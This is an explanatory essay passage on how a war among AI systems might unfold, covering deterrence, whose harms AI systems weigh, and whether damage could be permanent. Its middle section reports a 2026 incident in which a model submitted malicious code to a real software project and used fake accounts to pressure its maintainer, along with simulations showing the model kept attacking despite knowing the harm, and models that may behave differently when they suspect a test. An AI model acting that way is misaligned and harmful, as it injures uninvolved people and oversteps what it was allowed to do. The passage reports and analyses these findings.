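Law did little to protect neutral countries in the world wars, so its absence from a war among AI systems might not change much. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the United States took more than three years, until October 2020, to charge six Russian officers, all of whom lived in Russia. A government could still make the owners of AI systems pay for the damage those systems cause, which would give the owners some reason to keep attacks narrow. Courts would be less able to deter a system with no owner.

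Sympathy might matter more than it did in earlier wars. Developers build most AI systems to help people, so humans would often be the principals on whose behalf the systems act, not bystanders. A system that served people faithfully would not choose a war that ruined them.

A system can be faithful to some people and ignore the rest, as governments have done. Suppose A and B each serve a different billion of the world's 8 billion people, and a war would hurt everyone equally. Each system counts only the eighth of the harm that falls on its own people, so neither counts the three-quarters that falls on everyone else. If the two systems served only the shareholders of two companies, they would ignore nearly all of the harm. Giving every country its own AI system would mean that more people's losses were counted, but weak countries' systems might have as little influence as weak countries have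 had. The people a system serves might also be wrong about how much a war would hurt them, as people were in 1914.

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how an AI model treats a stranger who can help it finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, under what its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive conditions. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to its model Mythos 5, which had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment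 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The institute then replayed the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more information they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its task. But it did not attack less often, and it attacked in every run even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. In this case, a direct prohibition protected the bystander much better than knowledge of who he was.

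Newer models from Anthropic did better. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious program to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they did not suspect a test. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may not have believed anyone could get hurt.

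This is weak evidence about war. Mythos 5 was trying to solve a puzzle, with no rival and nothing of its own at stake. All the follow-up tests also involved cybersecurity. The plan depended on deceiving the maintainer, so the harm he faced was intended, and the incident does not show how a model would treat bystanders near a target. Developers could also train a system differently before trusting it with weapons.

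Incidents this serious also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, found four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems and no other incidents as serious. That search did not cover the institute's test. The rate is hard to interpret because only 9.2 million of the records showed signs of internet access, and most of those probably gave the model no reason to attack anyone. The incident is still a reason not to rely on a model's answers about harming strangers to predict what it will do during a difficult task.

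### Whether the damage could be beyond repair

Killing every human would be extremely difficult, even for an actor trying to do it. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering. The Sociable quotes its May 2025 conclusion that extinction was not plausible in any of the three cases "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explained in Scientific American that his team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to be a conclusive extinction threat.

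AI systems fighting each other would not be trying to kill everyone, which makes human extinction less likely. A war might combine several weapons, and RAND's report says that this would raise the risk. But even in the worst estimate of nuclear famine, about a fifth of the world's people would still have food. Accidental extinction therefore seems unlikely, at least from these weapons.

A permanent collapse is easier to imagine. Suppose a region needs 80 large transformers to run its water pumps and food plants. It has 100, and a war destroys 50. Its factory can build 3 a month, so it needs ten months to get back to 80, but its stored food lasts only three months. If undamaged regions send another 10 transformers a month, the repair takes a little over two months and most people survive. If the war has damaged those regions as badly, no help comes. And if the fighting continues and destroys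 3 transformers a month, the region never recovers.

While they waited for the transformers, people would ration food, move, dig wells and go back to older ways of farming. Cold Takes gives a more general reason for optimism: civilisation went through two world wars and many other upheavals in little more than a century without seeming to come close to collapse. West Germany and Japan were prosperous again within a couple of decades of 1945. But the survivors in both countries still had their land, and the victors wanted them as trading partners and allies.

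Survivors of a war among AI systems might have neither advantage. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robots do nearly all useful work, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines increases, and most people starve. The machines kill those who resist violently, but nobody sets out to kill the rest. If AI systems used land this way after a war, the survivors could dwindle for generations with no chance to rebuild.

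But the cause in that scenario is people's loss of economic and political power, not a war among AI systems, and that loss could also happen while AI systems were at peace. War could speed up the process, since each side would want more factories and power stations and would have little time to consider who was living on the land. It could also slow the process by destroying the machines. People would have a much better chance of recovering if they still controlled enough farmland, water and energy to feed themselves when the fighting ended.
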